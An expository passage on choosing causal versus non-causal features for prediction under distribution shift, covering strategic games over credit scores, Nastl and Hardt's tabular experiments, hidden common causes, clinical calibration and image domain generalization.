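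### Is the shared account an effect of repayment?

The scoring model predicts repayment over the following 18 months. The shared account's history predates that period, so it cannot be an effect of the outcome. Avery and colleagues suggest that it might still predict repayment because the authorised user may rely on the account holder for financial support, or may manage the household's money. In both cases, the account and the applicant's later repayment share a cause that is not in the credit record.

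Applicants who buy access create another influence on the feature, which gives the path:

E → shared account ← household finances → repayment

The shared account is a collider here, so using it in a model opens the path. This makes the account unsafe for the same reason as a shifting child, although it is only correlated with the outcome.

However, dropping authorised-user accounts makes the model worse at separating good payers from bad ones, especially among people with few accounts of their own. Avery and colleagues re-estimated their model without these accounts and compared the two versions using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap at any cutoff between the shares of bad and good payers who score below it. The gap fell from 57.1 to 57.0 percentage points for all borrowers, but from 42.7 to 40.2 for people with two or fewer accounts of their own.

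Authorised users in that group also lost an average of 5.2 points on a 100-point scale, or about 26 points on the scale of FICO, the best-known US credit score. Those whose oldest account was less than two years old lost an average of 4.4 points. Individual changes varied widely. Among authorised users with two or fewer accounts, 37% lost more than 7.5 points, while 21% gained more than 7.5. Protecting scores against bought accounts therefore lowers the scores of some people with short records who share an account for ordinary reasons.

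In 2007, FICO's developer announced that its next model would exclude authorised-user accounts. After warnings that this might violate Regulation B, the developer gave the accounts less weight instead. Reducing the weight can be better than excluding the accounts if few applicants buy them, as it was for the monitor with a limited shift. Avery and colleagues did not evaluate this option.

### Two aims for which the stable blanket is at least as good as the parents

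The leader could predict using only the outcome's parents. People could then change their predictions only by changing a cause of the outcome, such as the number of safety features in the car. In any given environment, the stable blanket's risk is no higher than that of the parents alone. But the stable blanket may still not be the better choice for the leader, because the follower may choose a different environment for each predictor.

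Theorem 3 of Kühne and colleagues states that the leader's loss with the stable blanket is still no higher than with the parents if the follower has either of two aims:

- The follower wants to make the leader's predictions as bad as possible, so Vₑ(f) = Rₑ(f).
- The follower wants a high or low average prediction and may pay a cost to change the features, so Vₑ(f) = 𝔼ₑ[α + βf(X) − cₑ(X)]. The numbers α and β are fixed, and the cost cₑ does not depend on the predictor.

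For the first aim, the leader's loss is simply the worst-case risk, so the result follows directly from the comparison in each environment.

The proof for the second aim uses the fact that both sets are invariant. Each predictor is the correct conditional mean in every environment, so its average prediction equals the average outcome there:

𝔼ₑ[f_PA(X)] = 𝔼ₑ[f_SB(X)] = 𝔼ₑ[Y]

The follower therefore gets the same utility from both predictors in every environment, so its best choices are also the same. In those environments, the stable blanket is at least as accurate as the other predictor.

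These equations also mean that a follower can raise the average prediction only by raising the average outcome, even though the stable blanket contains effects. For the earlier stable child X := Y + C + N, the predictor is (X − C)/2. If everyone raises X's other parent, C, by 3, X also rises by 3 and no prediction changes.

The theorem does not show that the stable blanket is the leader's best choice overall, because a follower may have no reason to cause the worst case. In the earlier example, the patient's monitor is A := Y + I + N₁ and the reference monitor is B := I + N₂. Suppose I is −1 and the follower, who wants a low average prediction, can either leave the patient's monitor alone or replace its reading with noise. The predictor (A − B)/3 has an average of 0 if the follower leaves the monitor alone and 1/3 if the follower replaces the reading. The follower therefore leaves it alone,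 and the leader's error is 2/3, compared with 1 for the stable blanket.

### An aim that reverses the order

For other aims, even the comparison with the parents can go the other way. In Example 9 of Kühne and colleagues, the follower sets X₁ to 0 or 1, and all variables are binary:

- Y is 1 with probability 1/2 if X₁ = 0, and 1/3 if X₁ = 1.
- X₂ := X₁Y

X₁ is the parent and X₂ is a stable child. The parent-based predictor outputs 1/2 or 1/3. The stable-blanket predictor also outputs 1/2 if X₁ = 0, but if X₁ = 1, X₂ equals the outcome, so the prediction is always right.

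The follower wants to minimise the average of the squared prediction, 𝔼ₑ[f(X)²]:

| Predictor | Average squared prediction, X₁ = 0 | Average squared prediction, X₁ = 1 | Follower's choice | Leader's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 1/4 | 1/9 | X₁ = 1 | 2/9 |
| Stable blanket | 1/4 | 1/3 | X₁ = 0 | 1/4 |

When X₁ = 1, both predictors predict 1/3 on average, but the stable blanket's predictions are all 0 or 1, so their average square is higher. The follower avoids the environment where the stable blanket makes no errors, so the leader does slightly better with the less accurate predictor.

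The same thing can happen when the follower cares about a cutoff, which may seem a more usual goal than squared predictions. Suppose the follower wants as many people as possible to have a prediction of at least 0.3 and, other things being equal, slightly prefers X₁ = 1 to X₁ = 0. The parent-based prediction passes the cutoff either way, so the follower chooses X₁ = 1. With the stable blanket, everyone passes if X₁ = 0 but only a third do if X₁ = 1, so the follower chooses X₁ = 0. The leader's scores are again 2/9 and 1/4.

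In credit scoring, Kühne and colleagues treat bought accounts as an example of the second aim in Theorem 3, which fits applicants who value every extra point equally. But the theorem does not cover applicants who only want to cross a cutoff, such as the one between subprime and near-prime.

### Simulated games

The five-feature simulation by Kühne and colleagues was a game of this kind. The follower could shift X₁, a parent, and X₄, a child, by at most b. In some games it maximised the leader's error, and in others it minimised the average prediction. The main equations of the linear version were:

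- Y := X₁ + 0.8X₂ + 0.4N_Y
- X₃ := 1.2Y + 0.5N₃
- X₄ := 1.4Y + 0.55X₂ + 0.2N₄ + shift

We can calculate the leader's errors from these equations. A follower who wants a low average prediction lowers both X₁ and X₄ by b. Lowering X₁ also lowers the outcome, so it does not make any of the predictors less accurate. Lowering X₄ affects only the predictor that uses it.

| Features used | b = 0 | b = 0.25 | b = 0.5 | b = 1 |
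|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| Stable blanket | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| All features | 0.016 | 0.037 | 0.099 | 0.345 |

A follower who maximises the error can do at least as much damage to the predictor with all features.

In the nonlinear version, the leader had to estimate the predictors from data, which gave the follower another way to increase their error. An estimated predictor is less accurate for kinds of cases that are rare in training, and the follower can make such cases common. Between b = 0.25 and b = 1, this explained the entire increase in error for the predictor that uses the parents, but only about 20% of the increase for the one that uses the stable blanket. The rest of that increase arose because the follower moved the outcome to values at which X₃ is less informative. With more training data, the errors of both predictors varied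 less with b, but the predictor that uses all features remained unstable.

### The light tunnel

Kühne and colleagues also played the game on a light tunnel with a coloured light source and sensors at three positions. Each position had an infrared sensor and a visible-light sensor. The outcome was whether the first infrared reading exceeded 12,500. The features were the three colour settings and the four readings at the second and third positions.

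Once the outcome was known, an infrared lamp and a polarising filter changed the two readings at the third position by amounts that depended on the outcome and the environment, so both readings were shifting children. The third infrared reading strongly predicted the outcome in the three training environments, but other settings of the lamp and filter could reverse the relation.

The follower tried to get the lowest average prediction by choosing among 49 candidate environments, but a bound limited the choice to those closest to a reference environment. In the widest game that Kühne and colleagues report, 24 were available. The follower used 500 observations from each to choose one, and the leader's error was measured on 500 other observations.

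Only the predictor with all seven features let the follower lower the average prediction. This predictor also had the highest error when the follower had many environments to choose from.

The predictor that used only the colour settings was stable but less accurate than it could have been. It was the stable-blanket predictor for the graph that the published information about the tunnel suggests. In that graph, the light source is the only common cause of the sensor readings, so readings at different positions should be independent once the colour settings are known. Tests at the 1% level rejected this independence in most of the training environments.

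Kühne and colleagues suspect a hidden common cause, such as background lighting. If so, the readings at the second position would contain information about the outcome that the colour settings lack. The follower's actions do not affect these readings, so they are safe to include. The tests are good evidence against the first graph, but they do not show that background lighting is the explanation.

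The leader did not need to know the correct graph to choose the features. Stabilized classification, the version of stabilized regression for yes-or-no outcomes, searched all 128 subsets of the features using only the training data. Only one subset passed both the invariance test and the cutoff for prediction error. It contained the colour settings and the two readings at the second position, the same features one would choose using the graph with a hidden cause. When the follower had at least five environments to choose from, no other predictor had a lower error.

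This search worked because the lamp and filter settings already differed between the training environments. But a leader often has only data collected before anyone had a reason to manipulate the features. The credit records in the simulation date from 2003, four years before companies began selling access to strangers' accounts, so an invariance test on those records could not have detected the practice.

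## What do tests on real data show?

In theory, a shifting effect can harm prediction without limit, but in practice the harm depends on how much real environments differ. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) compared predictors that used all available features with predictors that used only causes of the outcome. In all 16 prediction tasks, the predictors that used all features were more accurate, both in the training environments and in a new one.

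Each task has a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a person has diabetes, is unemployed or voted in a US presidential election. Fourteen of the tasks come from TableShift, a collection of datasets for studying distribution shift. Nastl and Hardt trained models on some groups of people and tested them on a held-out group, defined for example by region, level of education or type of health insurance.

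They sorted the features by hand, using published research and the advice of a medical practitioner:

- Causal features almost certainly influence the outcome, and the outcome is unlikely to influence them.
- Arguably causal features include all the causal ones. They also include features that influence the outcome but may result from it too, and features with a plausible but uncertain influence.
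- Anti-causal features are almost certainly effects of the outcome and are unlikely to influence it.

Some features, such as the year of the survey, belong to none of these groups.

| Task | Held-out group | All features | Causal | Arguably causal | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | People who are not white | 25 | 4 | 17 | 6 |
| Unemployment | People without a high school diploma | 26 | 11 | 21 | 3 |
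| Income above $56,000 | New England | 23 | 4 | 15 | 3 |

For diabetes, the four causal features are sex, education, marital status and having smoked at least 100 cigarettes. Body mass index, diet and exercise are only arguably causal, because people often change their habits after a diagnosis. The effects are high blood pressure, high cholesterol, stroke, heart disease, the time since the last cholesterol check and current health insurance. The last two depend on human decisions, like the culture order in the sepsis example.

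Nastl and Hardt trained about 42,000 models for the main comparison, including boosted decision trees, neural networks and methods designed for distribution shift. They selected models by accuracy on validation data from the training groups, so the held-out group did not affect the choice.

Using all features gave the highest accuracy in all 16 tasks, within the margin of error, and the arguably causal features did better than the causal ones. The size of the advantage varied greatly. In the plots, accuracy in the held-out group spans only about one percentage point for diabetes (roughly 82.5% to 83.5%) and unemployment (roughly 95% to 96%), but about 20 points for income (roughly 60% to 80%).

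In seven tasks, accuracy dropped significantly less in the new group with all features than with only causal features, although one might expect causal features to lose less even if they start from a lower level. Causal features had the smaller drop only for hospital mortality, where the causal model predicted the more common outcome for everyone. Causal models did essentially the same in seven of the 16 tasks, so the causal features in those tasks contained too little information for a useful test of robustness.

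Accuracy can also drop for reasons that have little to do with the features. In the diabetes task, a predictor that always predicts "no" is 4.7 percentage points less accurate in the held-out group, because diabetes is more common there.

Specialised causal methods did not change the result. Eight tasks had enough training groups for invariant risk minimization and four related methods, and none improved on standard models trained on the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction identified causes in only one of the six tasks where Nastl and Hardt could apply it. The PC algorithm, which infers a causal graph from independence tests, returned high blood pressure as the only cause of diabetes, although Nastl and Hardt classify it as an effect.

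### Effects of the outcome in five tasks

Nastl and Hardt found 20 features that they regard as effects, across five tasks (the three in the table, plus hypertension and poverty). They tested these features alone and also combined with the causal and arguably causal features.

Used alone, the effects predicted about as well in the training groups as always giving the same answer, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the held-out group. But adding them to either of the other sets raised accuracy in the held-out group in all five tasks.

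An effect that is unreliable alone can add less error when the model also uses other features, because the model gives it less weight. In the linear example with the parent X₁, the shifting monitor X₂ and the stable child X₃, a shift of size I in X₂ adds 0.44I² to the error of a predictor that uses only X₂, 0.25I² if the predictor also uses X₁, and 0.11I² if it uses all three.

Many of the 20 effects may also be stable. Unemployed people work fewer weeks whatever their education, so the number of weeks worked probably depends on unemployment similarly in every group. Whether someone has Medicaid, a US health programme for people with low incomes, depends on state rules, so this effect is more likely to shift. Nastl and Hardt did not separate stable effects from shifting ones, so their study does not test the stable blanket.

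They did test shifts in effects separately in a simulation. They trained on 1,000 cases and then shifted the outcome, the features or their hidden common causes by increasing amounts. Using all features gave the highest accuracy in the new environment unless only the effects shifted. Even then, the causal features did better only when the shift was strong, as in the linear example.

### What the comparison cannot separate

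"All features" adds three things to the causal set: effects of the outcome, causes that were too uncertain to include, and features that are merely correlated with the outcome. In 11 of the 16 tasks no feature qualified as an effect, so most of the evidence for using all features concerns the other two kinds. (Some arguably causal features may be effects too, since the definition allows it.)

Nastl and Hardt also removed features one at a time. Removing certain non-causal features significantly lowered accuracy in the held-out group, including marital status and employer health insurance in the income task, and opinions on abortion and gun control in the voting task. Nastl and Hardt suggest that such features indicate a person's social or economic circumstances. In the sepsis task, the identity of the hospital was useful. The held-out patients there had longer stays in intensive care, so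 a model can use what it learned about each hospital, which it could not do at a new one.

The causal sets are also incomplete, so the guarantee for the outcome's parents does not apply to them. The diabetes set, for example, leaves out body mass index.

In several tasks, the groups probably differ in a cause of the outcome. The hypertension models were trained on people of normal weight or below and tested on people who are overweight or obese. Nastl and Hardt list obesity among the influences on hypertension, but the task's features do not include body mass index. E therefore has an arrow into the outcome in the causal graph, and even a complete set of the recorded causes would not be invariant. Effects can be especially useful in this situation, as they were when a new strain made an illness more severe.

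Nastl and Hardt accept the theory but doubt that its assumptions hold in data like theirs. They argue that proponents of causal methods should now provide real datasets on which these methods succeed. They also offer an explanation for their result. If groups differ only in how common each combination of features is, the best yes-or-no prediction for each combination is the same in every group. A flexible model with enough data can learn these predictions, so discarding features would not improve them. This explanation does not cover cases where people with the same features have different chances of the outcome in different groups.

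A held-out group is also only one possible environment, while the guarantees for the parents and the stable blanket concern the worst one. New England differs from the rest of the United States in ordinary ways, and nobody has tried to make the features misleading. Using all features gave the highest error under the strong shift that Kostin and colleagues tested in the light tunnel. Results were mixed on the bicycle and Alzheimer's data, where the shifts were natural.

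To look for better subsets, Nastl and Hardt drew 500 at random in each of 14 tasks. In all but one task, none was significantly better than the full set of features. But 23 features have about 8.4 million subsets. If each subset was equally likely, 500 draws had about a 0.006% chance of including a particular one, such as the stable blanket.

The exception was a task that predicts whether a student will answer a question correctly in an online learning tool. Accuracy at new schools rose when the model did not use the skill that the question tests, such as rounding, as an input. The skill is clearly a cause of the outcome, but its distribution differs greatly between schools. Accuracy may have risen because the model had learned little about skills that were rare at the training schools. If so, the problem was estimation error, which can affect both causes and effects.

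### Hidden common causes

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) attributes Nastl and Hardt's result to hidden common causes that vary between environments. For example, a state's economic policies may influence both household income and whether a household receives food stamps. If the data don't include those policies, there may be no invariant set, as with unrecorded frailty in the sepsis example. Features that contain information about the hidden cause then become useful.

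A linear example shows how this works. Let U be the hidden cause, W a proxy for it and X₃ a stable effect of the outcome:

- X₁ := U + N₁
- Y := X₁ + U + N_Y
- W := U + N_W
- X₃ := Y + N₃

All noise terms and U have variance 1. The mean of U is 0 in training and m in the new environment. Least squares from the training environment gives these errors:

| Features used | Error | m = 0 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
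| X₁ | 1.5 + 0.25m² | 1.50 | 3.75 |
| X₁, W | 1.33 + 0.11m² | 1.33 | 2.33 |
| X₁, X₃ | 0.6 + 0.04m² | 0.60 | 0.96 |

The proxy W makes the predictor more accurate and less sensitive to the shift, even though W is neither a cause nor an effect of the outcome. The effect X₃ helps more than W in both ways, because it depends on the outcome's actual value. X₃ can help even if its own mechanism shifts. At m = 3, adding X₃ lowers the error as long as the offset in X₃ is between about −2 and 4.

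Reddy and colleagues' theory of additional features covers only proxies like W. Their definition of an "informative" feature excludes causes and effects of the outcome, and their simulation of such features contains no effects. Adding proxies reduced the error in that simulation, which supports using correlates of a hidden cause but is not evidence about using effects of the outcome.

Their experiments on real data do include effects, mixed with other features. They took tasks from TableShift and feature groups from Nastl and Hardt. The table gives average accuracy (%) in the held-out groups. VREx is a method that penalises differences in error between training groups.

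| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Neural network | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Group distributionally robust optimisation | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| Invariant risk minimization | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| VREx | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

Most of the improvement comes from adding the arguably causal features. The last column adds the features classified as effects, together with the remaining correlates. This lowered accuracy for three of the five methods and raised it by 0.3 percentage points for boosted trees, the most accurate method. Each accuracy is an average over five random settings of the method without tuning, so small differences mean little. But the results suggest that the large gap between "causal" and "all" is mainly due to omitted causes and features whose causal direction is uncertain.

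Reddy and colleagues also try to show that hidden common causes are present in eight of the datasets. They use mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. With X for the features, they estimate four quantities and find that all are above zero in every dataset. The estimates for food stamps are:

- I(Y; E) = 0.030
- I(X; E | Y) = 0.126
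- I(X; E) = 0.108
- I(Y; E | X) = 2.118

The last number cannot be right, because the information about a yes-or-no outcome is never more than 1 bit. Six other datasets also have values above 1 for this quantity. The four numbers should satisfy:

I(Y; E) + I(X; E | Y) = I(X; E) + I(Y; E | X)

The left side is 0.156 and the right side is 2.226. If the first three estimates are correct, the fourth should be about 0.05. The relation between features and outcome probably differs between groups, but by much less than the published figure implies. A difference would not prove that a hidden common cause exists, because the environment could also act on the outcome directly.

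Their main theorem has a related problem. They write Φ for a model's internal representation of the features and Ŷ for its prediction, and claim that with a hidden common cause:

I(Y; Ŷ) = I(Φ; Y | E) − I(Φ; Y | Ŷ)

The first term on the right is the information about the outcome within each environment, and the second is the part that the prediction leaves unused. Reddy and colleagues conclude that models should learn relationships specific to each environment. For features that cause the outcome, the proof assumes that I(Φ; E | Y) ≥ I(Φ; E) and I(Y; E) ≥ I(Y; E | Φ). But the identity that the four estimates failed to satisfy also holds for Φ, and it gives:

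I(Φ; E) − I(Φ; E | Y) = I(Y; E) − I(Y; E | Φ)

The first assumption implies that this difference is at most zero, and the second implies that it is at least zero, so both can hold only if it is exactly zero. A hidden common cause does not guarantee that. The linear example shows that hidden causes remain a plausible explanation, but the theorem does not prove it in general.

### Calibration in clinical models

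Nastl and Hardt, like Reddy and colleagues, measure accuracy, which can stay the same even when the predicted probabilities are badly wrong. A doctor deciding whether to treat a patient often needs the probability itself. Clinical researchers therefore assess both calibration and discrimination. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 20% of the patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the disease. It discriminates well if patients with the disease usually receive higher predicted risks than patients without it.

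*A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2024) argues that a change in the mix of patients affects a model differently depending on whether its features are causes or effects of the outcome. If the features are causes and only their distribution changes, calibration stays the same but discrimination may change. If the features are effects and only the frequency of the outcome changes, discrimination stays the same but calibration does not.

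For example, the earlier model that uses only immune status predicts a sepsis risk of 10% for patients with a weak immune system and 1% for the rest. It is calibrated at every hospital, but its discrimination varies. We can measure discrimination by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random patient with sepsis has a higher predicted risk than a random patient without it, counting ties as half. The AUC is 0.72 at a hospital where a tenth of patients have a weak immune system and 0.55 at one where nine tenths do.

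The disease test with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 has an AUC of 0.9 whether the disease affects 10% or 50% of people, but a model fitted to the 10% population is badly calibrated in the 50% population.

*A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* covers only changes in the mix of patients. If doctors change how they order a test, the way the outcome affects test orders changes too, and a model that uses those orders can lose both properties.

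*Assessing the transportability of clinical prediction models for cognitive impairment* tested the prediction about calibration. The researchers simulated patients from a causal model and created new settings by changing the distributions of age, the genetic risk factor APOE ε4, and the protein tau. They compared models that used the direct causes of cognitive impairment with models that used its direct effects. Calibration remained stable for models using causes but worsened for those using effects, across all four types of model tested, from logistic regression to boosted trees.

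The new settings were synthetic, and they differed from the original in patients' characteristics rather than in how doctors order or record tests. The researchers also note that the pattern depends on good calibration in the original setting. A model based on effects may still be better calibrated in the new setting than a poorly fitted model based on causes.

A simulation without a change of environment gives a different ranking. *Directed acyclic graphs and causal thinking in clinical risk prediction modeling* (2020) compared a logistic regression on the outcome's Markov blanket with several other prediction tools. The Markov blanket model was at least as well calibrated as each competitor in 57% to 98% of the simulated datasets, depending on the competitor, so the closest competitor was better calibrated in 43% of them. The Markov blanket model needed far fewer features than were available.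 The simulation assumed that the analyst knows the true graph and that there are no interactions or nonlinear relations.

This is evidence for including effects when the model will stay in the same environment. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* goes further and suggests that choosing features from the Markov blanket makes a model less likely to include variables that differ between settings. That does not follow in general, because the Markov blanket can contain direct effects of the outcome that differ between settings, such as the culture order. According to the review, the 2020 article advises using only the outcome's direct causes, which is safer if the effects may shift.

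### When treatment or record-keeping changes

Nastl and Hardt point to two medical cases in which causal modelling might have been more useful than it was in their own tasks. In one, Cooper and co-authors used data from 78 hospitals to predict the risk of death from pneumonia and identify patients who could safely stay at home. Caruana and co-authors later noticed that a model trained on hospital data would predict a low risk for patients who also had asthma. Hospitals routinely sent these patients to intensive care, which lowered their risk of death below that of other pneumonia patients, but patients with asthma who stayed at home would not receive this care.

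The misleading feature here is a history of asthma. It influences the outcome through treatment, so an analyst who kept only the causes of the outcome would still keep asthma. The analyst has to notice that sending patients home changes their treatment, and therefore the mechanism that produces the outcome.

The other case concerns how hospitals record data. Nestor and co-authors trained models on intensive-care records from 2001 and 2002 and tested them on later years. When the hospital changed its information system in 2008, the recorded measurements changed, and models trained on the raw data became much less accurate. Models remained surprisingly robust when experts had first grouped different measurements of the same biological quantity.

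Nastl and Hardt suggest that this may support causal modelling if the groups reflect causal relationships. A narrower interpretation is that the biology was stable but the recording process was not. Grouping the measurements removed some of the recording process's influence while keeping the biological information. An analyst may therefore be able to fix an unstable effect by redefining it instead of leaving it out.

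### Image recognition

With images, a method has to use statistical patterns in the training data to infer which parts of its representation are causal, so a good result does not confirm that it identified those parts correctly.

An early attempt, *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022), uses independence conditions from a causal graph to separate the causal parts of a representation, which it treats as general, from the anti-causal parts, which it treats as specific to a domain. It therefore discards all effects, including any stable ones. On real datasets, its average accuracy was similar to that of the other methods compared, but its accuracy in the worst domain was the highest.

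Larger comparisons have been less favourable to such methods. According to Nastl and Hardt, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found in extensive experiments on image datasets that no domain generalization method was systematically better than ordinary training on pooled data. Nastl and Hardt nevertheless describe 2024 results by Salaudeen and Koyejo, on photographs of wild animals and a dataset of urban and non-urban images, as promising.

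The conclusions differ partly because the studies use different measures. A method that gives up useful but unstable information can improve worst-case performance without improving average performance. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* also reports that choosing among trained models by tests of conditional independence worked better than choosing by validation accuracy, which is what Nastl and Hardt used.
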